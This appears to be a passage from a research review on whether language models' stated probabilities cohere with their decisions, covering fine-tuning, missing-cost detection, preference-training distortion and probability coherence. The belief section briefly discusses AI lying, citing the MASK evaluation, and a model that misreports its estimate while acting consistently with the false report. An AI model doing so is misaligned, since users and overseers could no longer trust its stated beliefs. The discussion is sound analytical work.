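The researchers trained models to respond in two styles. In the direct style, the desired response contained only the probability and the action. In the step-by-step style, the desired response began with the model's own reasoning, taken from the earlier answer whose probability was closest to the average. A program then set the final probability to that average and added a calculation of the expected payoffs.

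To test whether the models had learned a general rule, the researchers kept five subjects out of training: wildfires, gamma-ray signals, room occupancy, online purchases and heart disease. Each training run also left out two framings. In half the runs, the two made up a whole class, such as betting and trading. In the other half, they came from different classes, so the model still trained on a framing related to each one.

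The decision rule carried over better to new subjects than to new framings, whereas the stability of beliefs carried over better to new framings. The table gives the results for models trained to answer directly.

| Measure | New subjects | New framings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision error | Within 3 percentage points of familiar subjects for five models, and lower for the sixth | Higher for every model, reaching 16–43% when the whole class was new |
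| Excess belief distortion | Two to three times as high as for familiar subjects | At most 0.02 higher than for familiar framings |

This pattern makes sense because the two skills depend on different parts of the prompt. To apply the costs, a model has to match each payoff to its action and outcome, and that changes with the framing. The probability depends on the evidence, which changes with the subject, so a model trained on student records has had no practice at giving stable estimates about gamma rays.

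The contrast in belief stability may be partly an artefact of how the data were split. It is unclear from the description whether some test cases from familiar subjects also appeared in training with different costs. If they did, the model had already seen the desired probabilities for those cases.

Training the models to answer directly reduced their decision errors, even with a new class of framing. Their excess belief distortion also fell, to between 0.02 and 0.12.

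Step-by-step training produced the most consistent decisions. Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings. But when a whole class of framings was new, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than they had with step-by-step prompting and no training. A company that fine-tunes one of these models on insurance decisions could make it worse at evaluating a contract. The two larger Qwen models already reasoned fairly well without training, so it would be safer to test them on the new wording before fine-tuning.

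### Decisions with a missing cost

A model that always applies the costs may also produce a decision when the prompt omits one of them. If a missed dropout costs 80 and the probability of dropout is 0.30, offering support is the better choice only if an unnecessary offer costs less than 34.3 (0.30 × 80/0.70).

To test whether models notice a missing cost, the researchers removed the cost of a false positive, the cost of a false negative or both from half of the prompts. They replaced each removed cost with a sentence of similar length about an administrative detail, so that prompt length wouldn't reveal the omission. The model had to give a probability and choose one of four labels for what was missing (including "nothing"). It was supposed to make a decision only if both costs were present.

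Untrained models that answered directly chose the right label 11–43% of the time. Half the test prompts were complete, so always choosing "nothing" would have scored 50%. The model that scored 11% must have mislabelled most of the complete prompts as well as most of the incomplete ones, getting at most 22% of either group right. Reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but no untrained model exceeded 87%.

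Training on direct answers raised the figure to 85% for Gemma E2B and at least 93% for the other five models. These models still misapplied the costs in 12–27% of the complete prompts. Models trained to handle both tasks step by step were usually worse at deciding, with errors of 9–50%, and never better at choosing the label.

The researchers therefore combined two fine-tuned versions of each model. The first gives a probability and checks for missing costs. If a cost is missing, it names the cost and the process ends. If both costs are present, the prompt goes to the second version, which was trained only on complete decisions and reasons step by step. A response to an incomplete prompt counts as correct if the label is right. For a complete prompt, the decision must also follow from the model's stated probability.

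| System | Correct overall |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | at most 30% |
| Untrained, with reasoning or worked examples | about 70% at best, for the larger models |
| One model trained to answer directly | 78–94% |
| Two trained versions combined | 88–99% for five of the six models |

Gemma E2B was the exception, where the combined system came within two percentage points of the single trained model. The whole gain came from better decisions on complete prompts, because both systems used the same version to check for missing costs.

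Some of the replacement sentences, though meant to be irrelevant, have some bearing on the decision. One gives the length of the intervention as about 45 minutes, which a university might well regard as the loss from offering it unnecessarily. A model that treated 45 minutes of an adviser's time as worth spending to prevent a large loss would give sensible advice but fail the test. The prompt also includes an explicit question about whether information is missing, so the results don't show whether a model would point out missing information without being asked.

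When a cost is missing, a system has reasonable alternatives to refusing to decide. For medical triage, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend that it ask for clarification or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety.

### Small models and consistent mistakes

All of these results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Larger models have less to gain from this training. Smolin and Wilder found framing effects largely absent in the strongest models, and GPT-5.4 followed stated costs closely in the triage study without special training.

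The decisions also had only two actions, two outcomes and two costs. But a doctor can order another test, treat now or wait, and each choice may lead to several outcomes. Nobody has shown that training on choices between two actions prepares a model for such decisions. The trained models also did not learn to obtain the missing information they identified.

The most important limit is that the training rewards consistency rather than accuracy. If a model gives a 0.05 probability of dropping out to students who drop out 30% of the time, it is trained to keep giving 0.05. With costs of 20 and 80, it will withhold support, at an expected cost of 24 per student instead of 14. It would still score perfectly on both error measures. A developer who wants good decisions also has to check the probabilities against real outcomes.

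### Preference training that distorts probabilities

Training can also make accurate probabilities inaccurate, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. A language world model reads a description of an action and gives a probability to each possible outcome. The model in this study was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the action was a simulated robot arm pushing a small cube past a protected object.

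Nine of the 12 possible outcomes were hazards, in which the cube hit the object, fell off the table or did both. The researchers simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and measurement error to find how often each outcome occurred. After the model was trained on these frequencies, its estimates of the total hazard probability on new layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

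They then continued training with comparisons. A judge looked at two candidate outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened in a simulated push. The Bradley-Terry objective, a standard way to learn from such choices, raises the model's probability for the winner relative to the loser. If the two probabilities are p_w and p_l, the loss to minimise is

−log [p_w/(p_w + p_l)].

An outcome can win comparisons under this objective without ever occurring. In an invented example, a cube lands on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When it lands on the left, the middle is closer to the truth than the right, so the middle wins that comparison. When it lands on the right, the middle beats the left. Each of the three positions therefore wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, and the objective is at its minimum when all three have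 a probability of one third. If the protected object stands in the middle, the model's stated risk of a collision is now 33%, even though a collision can't happen.

The same thing happened in the robot study. Before training on the comparisons, the model gave 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the 80 simulations of a push. After training on 64 comparisons per push, the figure was 39.0% in one run and 43.1% in another. Collecting more comparisons didn't help, because the distortion comes from the training objective. Training on the same comparisons with an objective that accounted for the judge's rule kept the figure below 1%.

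A fixed rule allowed the robot to push only if the total probability of a hazard was at most 23%. The researchers had chosen this threshold for the original model, assuming that a hazard was three times as bad as a success was good. In one case the true hazard probability was 20.0%, so the push should have gone ahead, but the distorted model put it at 36.7%. In the main test, the share of all pushes that the rule wrongly blocked rose from 1.7% to about 13%. The average value of a decision was about a quarter lower than with the other objective.

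Neither of the error measures for consistent decisions would detect this failure, because the rule applied the threshold correctly to the probabilities it received, and those probabilities can stay the same when a prompt mentions costs. Changing the threshold to 42–46% removed most of the loss, but choosing that threshold required the true frequencies, and comparisons are supposed to work without them.

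The damage to decisions was less robust than the damage to probabilities. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that had dropped below the table but ended up on it. When Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment without them, training on comparisons still moved about 29 percentage points more probability onto outcomes that never occurred than the other objective did, but the average loss in the value of decisions fell to less than 1% of the value of a successful push. When a hazard was nine times as bad as a success was good, the distorted model did better than the alternative after 64 comparisons, because it overestimated risks and so was cautious.

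The study gives reason for caution about one training objective, but it does not show that chatbots have the same problem. Developers often train chatbots on human preferences with a related method, direct preference optimisation, which uses a reference model to limit how far the trained model can move. Shi and colleagues did not test that method.

### Penalising incoherence directly

Fine-tuning on examples requires consistent responses for the model to imitate. A program could write the calculation for the two-way decisions, but this is harder in other tasks. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains models that judge whether a scenario falls under one or more rules. In preliminary experiments, consistent examples were hard to generate because the models contradicted themselves so often, and training on them generalised poorly to new scenarios.

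The researchers switched to training the model with a reward. Before training, they asked it about each rule separately. During training, they rewarded it when its answer about several rules at once matched what those separate answers implied. For example, if it had said "yes" to one rule on its own, it should say "yes" when asked whether any of the rules applies. As in the decision benchmark, the standard comes from the model's own earlier answers, not from human labels.

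*Position* (2026) proposes self-consistency as a general training objective. One option is to train on the usual objective plus a weighted penalty for inconsistent answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a loss of this kind to penalise gaps between a model's predictions over short and long horizons.

These proposals don't specify which inconsistencies to penalise. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, identifies them using theorems from decision theory that state exactly when a set of choices or probabilities could come from a rational agent. He describes tests for probabilities, purchases and choices under uncertainty. Each test gives a penalty of zero when some rational agent could have produced the answers, apart from chance ties in the test for purchases.

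The penalty for probabilities uses de Finetti's result about bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives 0.30 to the student dropping out and 0.60 to the student staying, an opponent can spend 90 cents on two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if they win. Exactly one will win, so the opponent is certain to make 10 cents. Andrews sets the penalty equal to the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, counting each bet's stake as the amount it pays if it wins. The two stakes total $2, so the penalty is 0.10/2 = 0.05.

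This test can't detect misapplied costs. A model that gives 0.30 and 0.70 passes, even if it then withholds support when the costs are 20 and 80. The test for choices under uncertainty comes closer to detecting them, because it checks whether one belief and one attitude to risk could explain all of a model's choices. In that test, the model repeatedly divides a budget between securities that each pay out in one outcome, at prices that vary from round to round.

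In this invented example, the model has $50 to spend in each round, and each security pays $1 if its outcome occurs.

| Round | Price, student leaves | Price, student stays | Bought, student leaves | Bought, student stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 50 | 50 |

The model buys more of the first security after it becomes more expensive, and less of the second after it becomes cheaper. No fixed probability could lead a risk-neutral or risk-averse expected-utility maximiser to do this. The penalty depends on the size of the differences between the payoffs. Here the contradiction disappears if the test ignores differences of up to a sixth of the larger payoff, so the penalty is 1/6, or 0.17.

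Andrews would also describe the same problem to the model in several ways and count any contradictions as violations. This test would penalise a model for changing its purchases because of a paraphrase, but not automatically for screening a patient under a cost ratio and then declining the matching bet, because risk aversion can explain that difference. That is an advantage over the fine-tuning study, which counts every departure from risk neutrality as an error. But the test would still penalise some defensible behaviour, such as ambiguity aversion, unless developers used a weaker test instead.

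The proposal has not been tested experimentally. Andrews does not train a model, and he knows of no study that has applied this joint test of beliefs and choices to language models. So it is unclear whether a model trained on such penalties would become consistent on ordinary medical or financial questions, or only in artificial markets.

He also stresses that a coherent agent can still have terrible beliefs and goals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that training a model to agree with itself can strengthen faults it already has. Even a harmless preference could conflict with the user's instructions. For example, a model that treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, whatever costs the prompt stated, could pass all of Andrews's tests and still withhold support from the student at 0.30.

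## Whether one belief lies behind a model's answers

A model might put a student's risk of dropping out at 0.30 but withhold support when the threshold for giving it is 0.20. There are three possible explanations. The model may have one belief that it expresses on two scales, stating 0.30 but deciding as if the risk were 0.15. It may have one estimate for questions about probability and another for decisions. Or it may have no belief about the student, and the two answers are pieces of text with little connection.

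A developer can correct a difference in scale by moving the threshold, but a separate estimate behind the decisions would need separate testing. One student can't show which account is right. Over many students, the accounts predict different patterns:

| Account | Do stated probabilities predict decisions? | Would a second number per student improve the predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| One belief on two scales | Yes, after a correction for scale | No |
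| Two separate beliefs | Only as far as the two agree | Yes |
| No belief | No | No |

### Belief as a tool for prediction

The table treats a belief as something that predicts behaviour, a position philosophers call interpretationism. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder quote, hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a view of this kind, in which beliefs depend on the overall pattern of behaviour and require neither consciousness nor any particular internal mechanism.

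Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept every successful prediction and still deny that the model believes anything. If a hospital combines a risk formula with a fixed threshold, the calculated risk predicts every decision perfectly, yet few people would say that the formula believes a patient is ill. An interpretationist could answer that the formula does have a very minimal belief, or that its behaviour is too narrow for the word "belief" to be useful. Neither answer will satisfy someone who thinks that belief requires understanding.

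Evidence from inside a model might narrow the disagreement. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives a practical reason to look for such representations. If a model represents whether sentences are true and this guides its output, measuring the representation could help researchers predict and change what the model does.

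The dispute matters to researchers who study deception, because lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK, an evaluation of lying in language models, assumes that models have beliefs which researchers can elicit. A hospital that only wants to know which patients a model will screen doesn't need to resolve the dispute.

Behavioural tests also cannot detect a sophisticated agent that misreports its estimate and then acts consistently with the false report. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, who test whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities, describe passing such tests as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" that the model holds the belief.

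In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue about whether the word "belief" suits language models, the speaker argues that people's reported beliefs also depend on how they are asked and don't necessarily explain their decisions. If these inconsistencies ruled out belief in models, they would rule it out in people too. The useful question is how much of a model's behaviour one belief can predict.

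### Predicting some answers from others

Earlier work often compared two outputs at a time. Revealed Belief, a 2024 evaluation method, compared models' multiple-choice answers with the probabilities they gave to possible continuations of a text. The models frequently chose the correct answer but spread their probability over the continuations inconsistently, and they often failed to adjust it properly to new evidence. This gap is hard to interpret because either output may be a poor measure of a belief. For example, the probability of a continuation depends partly on which words people tend to write.

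Smolin and Wilder infer the latent belief z for each case from some of the model's 16 answers and use it to predict the others. They predict the 13 decisions from the three probability reports (the number and the two coarser judgements), and then the three reports from the 13 decisions. They fit the equations on about 320 of the 500 cases in each domain and score the predictions on about 100 others.

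Their main score is the concordance index, which extends the AUROC to answers other than yes or no. It is the share of pairs that the prediction ranks in the right order, counting only pairs of cases for which the model gave different answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a model screened two patients whose predicted chances of screening were 90% and 40%, and did not screen two others at 60% and 10%. Of the four pairs of a screened and an unscreened patient, only the one with 40% and 60% is in the wrong order, so the concordance is 0.75.

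For the most capable models, average concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, with R² values of 60% to 90%. Scores tended to rise with general capability, and weak models scored much lower. The relationship between z and decisions was shallow and noisy in weak models but closer to a step in strong ones, with few decisions to act below some value of z and few refusals above it.

This is good evidence against the third account for capable models. To test the second account, Smolin and Wilder gave each case two latent numbers and predicted each answer from the other 15. If a model had a separate belief for betting, its answers to three bets would help reveal that belief, so the second number should improve the prediction of its answer to the fourth. For all nine models in all three domains, the predictions were nearly identical to those made with one number.

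Weak models' answers are hard to predict, and the result suggests that noise or quirks of individual prompts explain this better than a second stable belief governing some of the answers. However, the test would not detect two beliefs that ranked the cases in almost the same order.

Smolin and Wilder seem undecided about whether weak models have beliefs. When they present the fitted thresholds, they suggest that even less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. In their closing discussion, they conclude that early language models are not necessarily well described as having beliefs at all. The two statements are compatible if describing a model as having beliefs can be more or less useful. If the beliefs attributed to a weak model predict its decisions only slightly better than chance, the description is of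 little use to someone who has to rely on those decisions.

### How much one stated probability reveals

Asking 16 questions about every patient would be expensive, so it matters how well a single stated probability predicts the other answers. Smolin and Wilder predict each remaining answer twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from all the other answers. They subtract 0.5 from each prediction's concordance, then divide the first result by the second. If the stated probability alone gave a concordance of 0.87 and all the other answers gave 0.90 (invented figures), the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

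For the best models, the ratio was over 90%, so a user can learn nearly as much about how one of these models will rank cases by asking one question as by asking 15. For weak models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary of the model's belief, and that belief was less closely related to the model's decisions.

A high ratio doesn't show that the stated probability is on the right scale, because each decision question has its own fitted threshold. A model's decisions can be predictable and still contradict its stated probability when a user applies the instructed threshold, as in the first account in the table. The two scales nearly coincide for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones.

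### Different reasoning in different conversations

Shared training could be a simpler explanation for high concordance. Two doctors with the same training would mostly agree about which patients are at risk, so one doctor's probabilities would predict the other's decisions, even though each has their own beliefs. Two conversations with the same language model might be like the two doctors, because they share everything the model learned in training, but the model writes different reasoning in each.

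Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They asked each model how likely the event was and told it to give its reasoning, but didn't ask for a number. They collected five passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain. Then they continued from each passage five times, asking for a numerical probability, which gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

For a given case, stated probabilities that followed the same passage were closer together than those that followed different passages. The passage typically accounted for about half of the variance, a share called the intraclass correlation. Because it is a share, it could be 0.5 even for a model whose answers hardly varied.

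In a second experiment, the researchers collected 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They predicted a model's answers after one passage using either its other answers after that passage or its answers after a different passage about the same case. Predictions based on a different passage generally kept some of their accuracy, so a model tends to hold some of the same beliefs across conversations. But predictions based on the same passage were usually more accurate, and sometimes much more so.

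Both results matter for comparisons between a probability from one conversation and a decision from another. In the kidney question, the man's stated risk averaged 0.12, against a threshold of 0.10. With independent estimates in the two conversations, the probability and the decision disagreed about 43% of the time. If both estimates are based on the same passage of reasoning, and that passage accounts for half of the variance, the figure drops to about 29%. Nearly a third of the apparent contradictions would therefore come from comparing two separate lines of reasoning.

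Researchers who average repeated answers also need to start a new conversation for each one. The average of five probabilities from separate conversations has 20% of the variance of a single answer. If all five follow the same passage, the figure is 60%, because averaging doesn't remove the variance that the passage contributes.

Whether to ask for the probability in a new conversation depends on what the user wants to know. Averages over many conversations are suitable for predicting how a model will treat patients in general. To explain one particular recommendation, the user needs the probability that goes with the reasoning behind that recommendation. Asking for it before the decision could influence the decision. A researcher can avoid this by using the design of the second experiment, which copies the conversation after the reasoning, then asks for the probability in one copy and the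 decision in the other.

The experiment covered only two models, neither among the strongest in the study. Still, it complicates the choice between one belief and several, because a model may have one belief in each conversation and somewhat different beliefs across conversations. If so, a model that answers "yes" in one conversation and gives a low probability in another could still be consistent within each conversation.

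### Consistency with the laws of probability

A belief can guide decisions reliably and still break the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a 0.15 probability that a patient has heart disease and, in another conversation, a 0.75 probability that he does not. The two should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.90. If the model still acts whenever its probability of disease is above the instructed threshold, its decisions are consistent with that probability. A model's probabilities can also sum to 1 while its decisions fail to follow them, as with the model that gave 0.30 and 0.70 for the student and still withheld support.

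Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured both properties in the same models. Their decision tests checked whether the stated probabilities captured the information behind a model's decisions. For the laws of probability, they used the law of iterated expectation, which requires a probability given with some fact unknown to equal the average of the probabilities given with that fact revealed, weighted by how likely each version is:

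P(disease) = P(disease | abnormal scan) × P(abnormal scan) + P(disease | normal scan) × P(normal scan).

In a hypothetical case, a model gives a probability of 0.40 that a patient's scan is abnormal. It estimates the risk of disease as 0.20 if the scan is abnormal and 0.05 if it is normal, so the weighted average is 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.11. If the model directly estimates the risk as 0.15 without knowing the scan result, the two figures differ by 0.04, or 27% of the direct estimate. If patients are treated when their risk is above 0.13, this patient would be treated based on the direct estimate but not the weighted average.

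The researchers applied this test to GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on the four diagnostic tasks. The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a conventional statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Part of this difference may be sampling noise, because a fitted statistical model gives the same answer every time. No language model was consistently best, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

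Some of these failures may arise because the answers came from separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in different conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must sum to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. This fits the branching experiment, but the coherence could also come from models using their earlier answers. A model that has already given an event a probability of 0.30 can subtract to get 0.70 for the event not happening, even if it would have given a different number in a new conversation.

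Random variation isn't always the main cause of incoherence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked for probabilities of an asset's next-day returns and found that averaging repeated answers made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities only modestly more coherent. Small changes to the prompt also affected coherence. The next-day forecasts were significantly more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days instead of the next two. This change carries no information about the next day's return, so the answers are hard to interpret as reports of one fixed set of probabilities.

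Splitting a question into steps can have a similar effect. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two classification systems, Jev and Laya, on 2,500 short texts each. In one question, a system chose directly among all the specific labels, such as the 150 possible customer requests in one dataset. In others, it first chose a broad category, then chose a specific label assuming each category was correct.

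The probability of a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities of the labels inside it. Making the two agree would have required moving an average of 22% to 35% of Jev's probability between categories, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% of Laya's. On the customer requests, combining the answers from the two steps lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. So a mismatch means that at least one set of probabilities is wrong, but we can't tell from the mismatch which set to use.

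Joy notes that a system may interpret the reworded question differently, and that claims about internal beliefs would need more evidence. Laya's settings make its probabilities more extreme when there are at least 11 options and less extreme when there are five or fewer, which could produce some disagreement even if the underlying scores were compatible. Neither system is a chatbot, so the gaps may differ in size in models such as GPT-5.

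### When a less coherent answer is better

The laws of probability also govern how a belief should change with new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability from the old one and from how likely the evidence would be if the event occurred and if it did not. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a study from July 2025, found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely.

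But following Bayes' theorem doesn't always give better answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a language model to take account of evidence, and measured how far each departed from the update the theorem requires. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so calculating correctly from it gives wrong answers.

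An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gives a patient a 10% risk of disease before a test, and states that the test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. By these figures, a positive result should triple the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. Asked directly for this probability, the model answers 40%, which contradicts its own figures. But if the test is really positive for only 15% of healthy patients, the odds should rise sixfold to 2:3, and 40% is correct. The model's direct answer may reflect medical cases in its training data, while its stated false-positive rate is a poor guess.

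With a decision threshold of 30%, the direct answer leads to treatment and the coherent one does not. Training the model to make its direct answer agree with its own calculation would remove the contradiction, but it would also leave the patient untreated.
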